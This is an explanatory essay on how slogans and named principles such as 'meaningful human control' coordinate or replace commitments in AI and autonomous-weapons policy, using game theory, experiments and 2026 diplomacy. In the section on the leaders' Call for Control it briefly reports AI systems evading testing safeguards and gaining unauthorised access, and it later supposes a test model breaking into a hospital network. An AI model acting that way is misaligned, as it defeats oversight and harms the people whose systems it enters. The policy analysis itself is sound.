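# Slogans and named principles in AI safety strategy: when they coordinate and when they replace commitments

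## What a named principle is and how words can coordinate

AI safety strategy covers the choices that companies and governments make to keep increasingly capable AI systems from causing severe harm, such as how fast to build them, which tests to run before release, and which uses to forbid. The people who make or try to influence these choices rely on named principles, which are short phrases that stand for a rule or an aim and that many actors repeat. Well-known examples are "red lines", "responsible scaling", "safe by design" and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's "AI-45° Law". Critics sometimes call a named principle a slogan, usually to suggest that people repeat it instead of acting. Chinese politics has a stricter version, the *tifa*, a fixed official formula whose exact wording signals policy.

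Economists and sociologists have worked out in some detail when a few repeated words can change what rivals do. Most of this work predates modern AI but applies fairly well to AI companies.

### Principles and commitments

A named principle differs from an operational commitment, which is a promise that specifies who acts, what measurable condition triggers the action, what the action is, the deadline, and who checks. Two invented sentences illustrate the difference, both about the risk that an AI model might help an untrained person make a biological weapon.

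> We will never release a model that poses an unacceptable biological risk.

> Institute Y will give the attached planning test to untrained volunteers, some using the model and others using only a search engine, and publish the scores within 30 days. If the volunteers using the model score more than 10 points higher, Company X will withhold the model from all customers from the day of the result.

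Both sentences forbid something, but nobody could establish on a given date whether the company had kept the first, because "unacceptable" has no measure and the company is the only judge of it. The second names an actor (Company X), a trigger (10 points), an action (withholding the model), a time (the day of the result) and a checker (Institute Y). Removing any one of these weakens the promise in a particular way. Without Institute Y, for example, the company would check its own compliance.

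A promise can pass the five-part test and still be a bad one, since 10 points might be a reckless threshold. The five parts also make a breach visible, but they don't ensure that it has consequences. Company X could publish the second sentence this year and drop it next year, and if nobody minded, the precision would have achieved very little. So the test has to be combined with an economic question about what incentives the company has to keep its promise.

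### Focal points and common knowledge

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place and could not communicate. A large share chose the information desk at Grand Central Station. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, an option people choose because each expects the others to choose it. The writer Colwell quotes his conclusion that any key "that is mutually recognized as the key becomes the key". According to the American Economic Association's *Testing one of the Nobel laureate's biggest ideas*, Schelling's survey was informal, and many of his students also chose the same hour, noon. In another of the book's puzzles, people had to find each other using only a map, and seven of eight respondents chose the bridge.

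Schelling told Steelman (2005), in *Thomas Schelling*, that the idea came from a road trip on which one of three friends got lost in San Antonio after a policeman made them move the car. The three then each spent an afternoon working out, without discussion, where they would meet if it happened again in another city. All three picked the main post office, because every city had exactly one, any policeman could direct them there, and their mothers were already sending letters to it.

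By 2005, Schelling said, students almost never gave Grand Central as their answer. Most of the students in the 1950s had attended single-sex colleges in New England and met their dates in New York, where every train from the colleges arrived at Grand Central. A focal point depends on shared habits, so a phrase that is obvious to AI researchers in California may not be obvious to officials in Beijing, or to the same researchers five years later.

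Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, think economists make too much of focal points, such as a traditional meeting place. People who need to coordinate can usually talk and agree on something better than what tradition supplies. This is surely right for two friends choosing a restaurant, but less clearly right for AI developers, who are commercial rivals, are subject to competition law and in some cases are in countries whose governments barely discuss the subject. They may have to coordinate through a public phrase instead.

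A named principle has to be public because coordination depends on common knowledge, the condition in which everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Michael Chwe's *Rational Ritual* (2001) uses this idea to explain ceremonies and advertising. For example, Apple introduced the Macintosh, which was incompatible with existing computers, during the 1984 Super Bowl. A buyer would want one only if many others bought one too, and each viewer knew that many others were watching. Similarly, if ten companies each receive a private email proposing "red lines", none of them knows whether the other nine have seen the proposal. If they sign the same text together on one stage, each knows that the others have heard it too.

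### Cheap talk

Usually, though, people can sign a statement and later ignore it without penalty. Economists call a statement cheap talk if it binds nobody and making it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Farrell and Rabin argue that cheap talk can still matter, because listeners act on what they hear and those actions affect payoffs. In their example, Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer has one demanding job and one undemanding job. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she tells the truth and the employer believes her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claim to high ability, because she would make it either way.

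Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to statements about what a speaker intends to do. A message is *self-committing* if the speaker, once believed, has a reason to carry it out. It is *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A message that passes both tests is highly credible. But there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which listeners ignore every word and speakers therefore have no reason to choose their words with care. Farrell and Rabin consider this equilibrium absurd for people who share a language and have no reason to lie.

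Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) analysed the case where two sides' interests overlap without matching. In a numerical version of their model, a developer knows how dangerous its AI model is on a scale from 0 to 1. A regulator thinks all values are equally likely and will set the strictness of its rules to match its best estimate. The developer wants that estimate to be 0.1 below the true value, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the outcome it wants. Exact reports then fail because the developer would understate the danger and the regulator would correct for it.

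Two vague words can still convey information. Suppose the developer wants the regulator to believe the danger is 0.1 lower than it is, and says "low" for any danger under 0.7 and "high" for anything above. The regulator reads "low" as 0.35 and "high" as 0.85, the midpoints of the two ranges. At exactly 0.7, the developer wants the regulator to believe 0.6, which is halfway between those readings, so it has no preference between the words. Below 0.7 it prefers "low" and above 0.7 it prefers "high", so it tells the truth. With the same gap of 0.1 between the true danger and what the developer wants believed, a third word would give it a reason to lie. Once the gap reaches 0.25, even two words fail, and only "babbling", which conveys no information, is left. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, calls the result a kind of "intentional vagueness" that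 still informs. How much a vague phrase can convey depends on how far apart the parties' interests are.

AI companies also speak to several audiences at once. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, showed that a second audience can either discipline a speaker or undermine what the speaker tells the first. Having both audiences disciplines a developer because it cannot promise regulators caution and investors speed in the same public sentence. But a developer that warns regulators that its next model is dangerous also tells investors that the model is powerful, and regulators who notice this have less reason to believe the warning.

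### Two games between AI developers

Suppose two developers each choose whether to pace or to race. Pacing means holding development to a speed that safety work can match. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and the other's are symmetric.

| | Other developer paces | Other developer races |
|---|---|---|
| First game: pace | 4 | 0 |
| First game: race | 3 | 3 |
| Second game: pace | 4 | 0 |
| Second game: race | 5 | 1 |

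In the first game, racing is the safe choice because it always yields 3. Pacing yields 4 if the other developer also paces and 0 if the other races. If a developer thinks the other will pace with probability *p*, pacing yields 4*p* on average, which is more than 3 only when *p* is above 0.75. Both developers pacing and both racing are stable outcomes, but each developer is worse off when both race.

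In this game, a shared phrase can change what developers do without changing any payoff. At *p* = 0.6, pacing is worth 2.4 and racing is worth 3, so the developer races. If both sides repeat the phrase in public and this raises *p* to 0.8, pacing is worth 3.2 and the developer paces. The promise "we will pace if you do" is self-committing. A developer that means to race also gains nothing by making the promise falsely, because it gets 3 whatever the other does. The effect depends on where beliefs start, since a phrase that moved *p* from 0.2 to 0.5 would leave both developers racing. Common knowledge matters so much in this game because each developer has to estimate what the other expects of it.

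The second game is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer who races gets 5 if its rival paces and 1 if its rival races, while a developer who paces gets 4 if its rival paces and 0 if its rival races. Racing is better by 1 whatever the rival does, so raising *p* no longer helps. Even a developer who was certain that its rival would pace would race. Each developer also wants its rival to believe it will pace, whatever it plans to do, so the message fails both of Farrell and Rabin's tests. Two developers who endorse the same principle therefore end up with 1 each, when they could have had 4 each by pacing.

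A penalty for racing changes the second game if its expected cost is above 1. Expected cost is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. A fine of 4 with a one-in-five chance of detection has an expected cost of 0.8, which is too low to deter racing. If the chance of detection rises to one in three, the expected cost of the same fine is about 1.3, and pacing becomes the better choice whatever the other developer does.

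The threat of retaliation can take the place of a fine. If the game repeats indefinitely and each developer will race forever once the other has raced, a developer that races first gains 1 in that round and loses 3 in every later one. If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses are worth 3*d*/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 1 when *d* is above one quarter. This takes little patience, so rivals could in principle keep to pacing without a regulator. They would have to be able to see each other's conduct, which again requires the fifth part of an operational commitment. They would also have to believe there will be later rounds, and a developer does not believe this if it expects the first company past some level of capability to win permanently.

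Much of the disagreement over whether AI companies can slow down together is plausibly about which half of the table is right. The two halves differ only in what a developer gets for racing. Someone who thinks racing against a cautious rival brings lasting dominance is in the second game, and someone who thinks it mostly brings a shared risk of disaster may be in the first. Two developers could also disagree about this, in which case the same phrase would reassure one and only alert the other to an opportunity to race.

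### What happened in the laboratory

Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, tested a game very close to the first one. Paid subjects played repeatedly against randomly assigned, anonymous partners. The safe choice always earned 800 points. The risky choice earned 1,000 if the partner also took it and nothing otherwise, so it was the better bet if a player thought the partner was more than 80% likely to take it. Some subjects played without communicating. In other sessions, one player first made a non-binding announcement of an intended choice, and in others both players did so simultaneously.

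*When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, by Ellingsen and Östling, reports that pairs of players reached the better outcome 0 per cent of the time without communication, 53 per cent with one-way announcements and 91 per cent with two-way announcements. Crawford attributes the difference between one-way and two-way announcements to reassurance, because a player who speaks but hears nothing back still has to guess what the other will do.

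Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, reran this game in Manchester and then changed the payoffs slightly. They used 160 subjects in eight sessions of ten rounds, and in half the sessions each player completed the sentence "I intend to choose" before moving. With the original payoffs, talk raised successful coordination from 2 to 70 per cent. In the altered game, the safe choice paid 700 if the partner also played safe and 900 if the partner took the risk, so every player wanted the partner to take the risk, whatever they planned to do themselves. In that game, talk raised coordination only from 5.5 to 18.5 per cent.

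The subjects made almost the same announcements in both games but kept them far less often in the altered one. When both players had announced the risky choice, both followed through 137 times out of 148 in the original game and 32 times out of 130 in the altered one. Talk also raised the share of mismatched pairs in the altered game from 27 to 47 per cent. Multiplying the outcomes by the payoffs gives average earnings there of about 638 points a round with talk, slightly less than the figure of about 649 without it. Mutual risk-taking was still an equilibrium in this game, so a mild temptation, well short of a prisoner's dilemma, was enough to remove most of the benefit of talk.

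The size of the original effect is not settled either. Ellingsen and Östling cite a later experiment with somewhat different payoffs in which two-way talk produced only 34 per cent coordination, compared with 52 per cent for one-way talk. They also report that when both players wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, one-way announcements raised coordination from 48 to 95 per cent, while two-way announcements raised it only to 55. This looks relevant to AI policy, where companies and governments often propose their own names for roughly the same idea.

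A proposal from outside can also work. Crawford describes an experiment in which the players could not talk but received a public, nonbinding suggestion about what to play. Coordination rose from 40 to 98 per cent when the suggestion pointed to one of several equally good and fair outcomes, but was 16 per cent when it pointed to an unfair one. An international body that cannot enforce anything is in a similar position, and the result suggests that its choice of principle matters more than its lack of power, at least while the parties are in something like the first game.

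AI development involves more than two companies. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, studied groups of nine and found that talk helped even in a game where everyone's earnings depended on whoever made the least effort, much as one racing developer could undo the caution of eight others. However, Ellingsen and Östling quote a summary of such experiments that calls the communication large groups need "extreme", because everyone has to send a message and know what all the others were. Results for competing firms are more discouraging. In the experiment reported in *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion*, nonbinding price announcements helped firms coordinate on a high price only when there were two similar firms, whereas unrestricted written discussion worked in every market structure.

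These subjects played for modest sums with their payoffs printed in front of them, while AI developers have more at stake and no such list of payoffs. A more important difference for named principles is that every announcement in the Cooper and Clark experiments named one of two available moves, which "safe by design" does not do. Two companies can both announce it, believe each other, and still act quite differently.

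### What vagueness buys and costs

Vagueness is often deliberate. The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg (1984) described strategic ambiguity, wording left vague so that parties who disagree can all accept it. Eisenberg was writing about organisations, where a loosely worded mission lets departments cooperate without first agreeing on what they are cooperating for. Vague wording also lets a speaker later deny having meant anything inconvenient. It may be the only way to get rival governments at an AI summit to sign the same statement, but a signatory can then use the vagueness to deny a commitment when somebody tries to hold it to the text.

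Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer (1989) gave a more hopeful account in their study of a zoology museum at Berkeley in the early twentieth century. Amateur collectors, trappers, administrators and biologists wanted different things from the museum, but they worked together through "boundary objects" such as specimens and maps, which each group could use in its own way while still recognising them as the same thing. A phrase like "red lines" can plausibly serve this purpose for diplomats, engineers and lawyers. However, the museum also gave its collectors exact instructions for preparing and labelling each animal, and AI principles frequently lack strict procedures of this kind.

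Political scientists have treated the same property as a source of power. Daniel Béland and Robert Cox (2016) use the term "coalition magnet" for an idea that attracts groups with different interests and that political entrepreneurs can use to unite them. One of their examples is "sustainability," which environmentalists and manufacturers can both support, partly because neither has to accept the other's definition. Such a coalition can win votes and budgets that no precise proposal would have won, but it is liable to split when someone drafts the rule, because drafting requires choosing a definition.

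An organisation may also never draft the rule. John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt formal structures because society regards them as proper, and then keep those structures from affecting their everyday work. This is decoupling, in which an organisation formally adopts a principle but doesn't change its practice. Meyer and Rowan observed that decoupled organisations avoid close inspection and count whatever is easy to count, so a hospital reports how many patients it treated, not how many it cured. An AI company could do the same by adopting a principle, appointing a committee to oversee it and launching its models on the dates it had already chosen. This doesn't require bad faith, since the committee may be sincere but have no say over the launch date.

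Vague wording makes decoupling easier because there is no clear point at which anyone could notice it. But a vague phrase may also be an early version of something firmer, and the two cases are hard to tell apart at first.

### How to tell whether a phrase had an effect

Timing is the easiest evidence to get. The phrase has to come before the change that people credit to it, and the change should not already have been under way. Copied wording is stronger evidence. If a statute or contract repeats a distinctive expression, or better still an unusual definition, the drafters probably had the source in front of them. But copying takes little effort, and it can show that a phrase spread without showing that it had any effect. Stronger evidence includes a budget, a new team with authority to stop a release, a legal duty, or a delayed launch.

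The hardest part is judging what would probably have happened anyway. Schelling's account of nuclear weapons, in the interview with Steelman, shows one useful way to do this. The Eisenhower administration repeatedly described nuclear weapons as weapons like any other. Officials under Kennedy and Johnson described them as fundamentally different, and Schelling thought these statements helped build a taboo that "may have dissuaded" Nixon from using them in Vietnam. The timing fits, and the contrast between administrations serves as a rough comparison group, but Schelling's claim is still tentative. Schelling also offered two explanations for Israel's restraint in 1973, and only the first, fear of worldwide condemnation, has much to do with the taboo. The second was fear that Israel's enemies would acquire nuclear weapons and use them.

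Researchers can rarely study the effect of a named AI principle through a comparison as clean as a change of president. The closest substitutes are companies that never adopted the phrase, drafts of a rule written before the phrase became popular, and countries that reached a similar rule under another name. If a developer had already scheduled its safety tests when the phrase appeared, the phrase explains only what the tests are called.

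## From 2013: "meaningful human control" and AI ethics principles

"Meaningful human control" is one of the oldest named principles in AI policy, and diplomats were still arguing about it in November 2026. It concerns autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Companies, governments and other bodies later published dozens of lists of ethical aims for AI in general, mostly between 2016 and 2020. Researchers have since studied whether these bodies agreed with each other, and whether a written code changes what developers do.

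### How a campaign phrase reached the United Nations

In March 2013, the British defence minister Lord Astor told the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would "always be under human control". Article 36, a small British campaign group, replied the next month in *Killer Robots*, a paper on UK policy. The group complained that the government had not explained what counted as control, and asked it to commit to "meaningful human control" over individual attacks.

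Heather Roff and Richard Moyes gave the reasoning in a 2016 briefing paper for the group. Most people reject the idea of a machine using force with no human control. But somebody who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control either. Roff and Moyes argued that control is meaningful only if the technology is predictable, its user has accurate information about the weapon and its surroundings, and someone can intervene in time and is accountable for the result. They acknowledged that other adjectives were available but preferred "meaningful" partly because it was broad, and they expected governments to work out the details.

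The reference to individual attacks is more exact. The law of war requires commanders to judge whether each attack distinguishes fighters from civilians and avoids excessive civilian harm. If a weapon roams for hours and strikes several targets, the single decision to launch it has to replace many of these judgements.

The phrase spread quickly. The first UN expert meeting on autonomous weapons took place in May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Some delegations found the phrase useful and others wanted more study. In July 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter in which AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The letter copied Article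 36's wording, which makes the group's influence on the vocabulary of the debate fairly clear.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof observed in 2016 that almost everyone supported meaningful human control but that there was no consensus on what it required. She thought its imprecision helped to explain its popularity. When the CCW states adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019, they left the phrase out and wrote instead that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, and that "human-machine interaction" should ensure compliance with international law. Although the phrase had been kept deliberately open, it could not win the consensus that the CCW requires, mainly because some military powers disliked the word "control".

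### What each wording permits

An invented example helps compare the positions. A drone patrols 100 square kilometres for six hours and attacks any vehicle whose shape and heat match a tank's. Its operator chose the area and can recall the drone, but does not see or approve its targets.

Article 36's wording probably rules this drone out, because nobody knows in advance which vehicles it will attack or what will be next to them. The same drone might be acceptable over one square kilometre of empty desert for ten minutes, since the operator could then foresee roughly what it would do.

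The US Department of Defense had chosen its own wording before the campaign began. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US diplomats say that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the battlefield, and that judgment does not require manual control. A commander who decides where, when and why to launch the drone may already have exercised enough judgment. US officials also argue that automated guidance can make weapons more accurate, in which case more manual control could mean more civilian deaths. This is a reasonable objection to treating control as an end in itself, but the department still decides what is appropriate.

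The directive does include a procedure. Senior officials, identified by office, must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. The vague American phrase therefore comes with a named actor, a trigger and a deadline, which makes it closer to an operational commitment than anything the campaigners have obtained in Geneva, but no outside body checks compliance.

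China told the UN talks in April 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. In working papers that year and in 2022, it gave such weapons five characteristics:

- they are lethal;
- no human intervenes at any point while they carry out the task;
- nobody can stop them once they have started;
- they kill regardless of conditions and targets;
- they learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations.

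On the natural reading, China considers a weapon unacceptable only if it has all five. The drone falls outside the definition because its operator can recall it. A drone that nobody could recall would also fall outside it if it could tell a tank from a bus. Few armed forces would want a weapon that met the definition, and existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. A ban on these terms would restrict China very little, so its support for one is weak evidence of restraint.

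The UK long said it did not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, but the Ministry of Defence reserved that term for machines that could understand "higher-level intent", which no existing machine could do. A House of Lords committee concluded in 2018 that this definition was out of step with those of other governments. In 2022, the ministry adopted "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean live supervision or just limits set in advance. A drone would therefore be allowed if officials considered its area and flight time suitable.

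| Wording | Who decides what it requires | The six-hour drone |
|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful human control" over individual attacks (Article 36) | Governments, in a future treaty | Probably forbidden |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" (US) | The Department of Defense | Allowed, usually after senior review |
| Ban on weapons with five characteristics (China) | Anyone who can apply the definition | Allowed, because the operator can recall it |
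| "Context-appropriate human involvement" (UK) | The Ministry of Defence | Allowed if officials accept its limits |

All three governments could therefore field this drone and say publicly that humans remained in control. China's definition is the most precise of the four wordings and the most permissive.

### Human control between Washington and Beijing

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers much less than Article 36's phrase, but it is clearer because a nuclear launch is hard to confuse with anything else. It is probably also self-committing, in Farrell and Rabin's sense, because neither leader has an obvious reason to want software to start a nuclear war.

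The main gap is that Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision itself, not what happens before it. A president with a few minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of incoming missiles is formally in control but may have little real choice. The US, UK and France had addressed this in a joint 2022 paper that promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the US nor China gained any means of inspecting the other's command systems.

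Xi has also applied the idea to AI in general. China's 2021 ethical norms for AI and its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative both state that AI should always remain under human control. Xi repeated this in July 2026 and again at the White House on 24 September, where, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), he said that China and the United States had the capability and responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". Donald Trump had just posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails.

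Such stable wording over five years looks like a *tifa*. If so, Chinese officials and companies can infer from it that control is an approved subject, which may make it easier for them to spend money on control. The wording is much less useful to foreign governments, because it doesn't specify which systems need control or what a developer must do when control fails.

The September summit did produce one practical step. The U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits in November and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). According to the White House, both sides also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but Xinhua's list refers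 only to artificial intelligence. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, instead emphasized jointly preventing the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

An incident channel could matter more than any of these words, because it would let each government ask quickly about the other's conduct when something goes wrong. But Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to report. The Chinese government's statement ran to one page and was "light on details", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The September announcements did not establish whether Beijing would have to call Washington if, for example, an experimental Chinese model broke into an American hospital's network during a test. Either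 government could therefore decide afterwards that such an event had not been an incident.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI. In the remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), his description of the agreement's scope narrows. He began with "any military decisions" that AI makes, but by the end of the sentence he was ruling out autonomy only for "major military actions". He later said that "no major military operation" should start without human involvement.

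"Any military decisions" would include each attack by the six-hour drone, but a single drone flight is probably not a major operation.

The understanding does poorly on the five-part test for an operational commitment:

- **Who acts:** the United States and China, which is clear.
- **Trigger:** a "major" military action, with no measure of what is major.
- **Action:** a human must be "involved". An officer who approves a list of 1,000 targets without reading it is involved, and so is the person in Roff and Moyes's example who presses the button when prompted.
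- **Deadline:** the human presumably has to be involved before the operation starts, but Bessent gave no date from which the understanding applies.
- **Who checks:** nobody.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) likewise pointed out that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Bessent's remarks are also only one government's account of a private conversation. A focal point requires common knowledge, which two leaders can create fairly easily by publishing the same sentence.

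Both governments probably intend to keep people in charge of large operations, and hearing each other say so could still reduce the fear of a surprise attack by machines. But they are most tempted to remove people where speed matters most, such as in drone swarms and air defence, and the word "major" in the understanding lets both sides exclude those cases.

### One night in Geneva

In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the CCW states were in Geneva deciding whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiations. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, and the US, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an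 agreement. The UK had not backed an earlier call by 50 states for a negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which draws on reporting in the Guardian.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the text through the week. A clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as one for "protocol". On Friday afternoon, delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the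 prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The conference agreed to draw up an instrument by 2028 but did not decide whether it would be binding. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the news agencies reported the same outcome. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" but also said the glass could be seen as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

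This is an unusually clear case of strategic ambiguity, since diplomats kept removing words until no government objected to the text. Supporters gained a mandate and a date, which they had lacked for over a decade, but gave up the wording that would have distinguished drafting a law from holding further discussions.

The American position shows how a principle can take the place of a commitment. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), again summarising the Guardian, reports that the US told the conference Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control that week, but remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty. If this second-hand account is right, the US cited human control as a shared aim while resisting the process that could have defined it. China reportedly expressed support for a new protocol, or willingness to accept one, but this would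 commit it to little if the protocol used China's own definition.

Despite all this, those who want a treaty still use Article 36's phrase. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to preserve it. In a speech to the Security Council three days after the Geneva decision, UN Secretary-General António Guterres defended human control over the use of force and again asked for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported.

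### The leaders' Call for Control

Control has meanwhile become a demand about civilian AI too. On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders made a joint appeal, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). "Frontier" here refers to the most capable general-purpose models. The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They made three demands:

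1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

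The signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Norway, Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, along with Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. No American, Chinese or British leader signed, and neither did the president of France. The signatories are geographically widespread but have very little direct power over the companies the Call concerns, most of which are in the US or China.

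The Call has more content than the Shenzhen understanding, but it does not pass the five-part test either. It assigns actions to whole categories of actors, and none of the 22 leaders promised to do anything themselves. The trigger for convening states is a capability threshold that nobody has set. Some actions are fairly concrete, such as testing before deployment, while others are weak, such as the proposal to "explore creating" an institution. The Call sets no deadlines. Its best feature is that it provides for checks by independent evaluators and by a body that could verify what states and companies report, though neither has a name or a budget.

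The word "mandatory" is also a problem, because the leaders addressed this demand to companies, and a company that can rewrite its own testing protocol cannot make testing mandatory for itself in any strong sense. Governments can, and several signatories already had. EU law obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. For EU members, part of the Call amounts to asking other countries to accept duties that EU companies already have. That is arguably a sensible use of a joint statement, but it is not a new commitment.

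The first chance to look for an effect came two months later, at the UN Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados on 23 November. According to the Finnish transport ministry, as reported in Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, the summit's main message was that AI development should be human-centric and well governed, with benefits shared more evenly. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Call. The timing fits, and the leaders had also written about unequal access to AI's benefits. But Finland's president helped launch the Call, so Ranne is not a neutral judge of its influence, and "human-centric" was already a standard term in AI policy years earlier.

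### Eighty-four lists of principles

"Human-centric" comes from the earlier wave of AI ethics principles. In January 2017, researchers and executives at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on 23 principles, including one on human control. Google published its own list in 2018. Two more lists followed in May 2019, one from a coalition of Chinese institutions in Beijing and one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

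*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) collected 84 such documents and sorted their contents into 11 principles, none of which appeared in every document. Transparency appeared in 73, justice or fairness in 68, responsibility and the avoidance of harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

These totals suggest considerable agreement, but the researchers found that the documents differed over how to interpret each principle, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to implement it. On transparency, some called for developers to disclose source code or data, and others called for them to disclose a system's limitations or simply the fact that they were using AI. A company that published all its code and a company that only told users they were talking to a chatbot could both call themselves transparent. The principles could also conflict, since making a system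 fairer may require collecting more data about minorities, while protecting privacy may require collecting less.

A count of documents is also a rough measure of opinion, because it gives a short corporate web page the same weight as a government report. Organisations copied from each other too, so 73 mentions of transparency are not 73 independent judgements that it matters.

Brent Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that the apparent consensus could hide deep political disagreement. His main comparison was with medicine, where four broad principles (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice) have guided practice for decades. He thought they worked there because of things that AI development lacks:

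- Doctors and patients share the aim of the patient's health, and doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first. A developer's employer usually has other interests, such as profit.
- Medicine has a long professional history that tells doctors what good conduct looks like in particular cases.
- Hospitals have tested ways to turn principles into practice, such as ethics committees.
- A doctor who behaves badly can lose a licence or face a lawsuit. Nobody needs a licence to develop AI.

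The comparison may make medicine look better than it was, since abuses occurred even under codes and licences. It also applies less well to AI developers who face binding rules, as some now do. But the argument is quite a good explanation of why a principle might fail even when everyone who signs it is sincere.

Google's list illustrates the last point. After employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, the company promised in 2018 not to design AI for weapons. This was much more definite than most AI principles, since outsiders could recognise a clear breach. Google removed the promise from its principles in February 2025, and no regulator or professional body had the power to object.

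### Does a code change decisions?

Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether a code of ethics changes developers' decisions in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*. The ACM, the main international association of computing professionals, had just updated its code. The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios that required decisions about matters such as collecting user data, reporting a problem, and being honest with a customer. They explicitly told some participants to consider the ACM code, and observed no effect on their decisions compared with those of a control group.

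The experiment cannot show that codes never work. If the 168 participants were split evenly, each group would have 84 people, and a difference of less than about 15 percentage points on a single yes-or-no decision would be hard to tell from chance. Participants were answering hypothetical questions after a brief encounter with the code. In a real company, a code might work more slowly, for example by giving an engineer something to cite when refusing a manager's request. The study also wasn't specific to AI developers. Still, it found no support for the simplest account of how principles might help, in which people read them and then behave better, so a defense of principles probably has to rely on a less direct mechanism.

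### Principles as drafts of law

The usual reply is that principles help prepare for legislation. A legislature can rarely regulate a new technology immediately, and in the meantime a list of principles lets officials, companies and campaigners agree on which subjects a law should cover. On this view, codes do little to change individual decisions because they are really meant for the people who will draft the rules.

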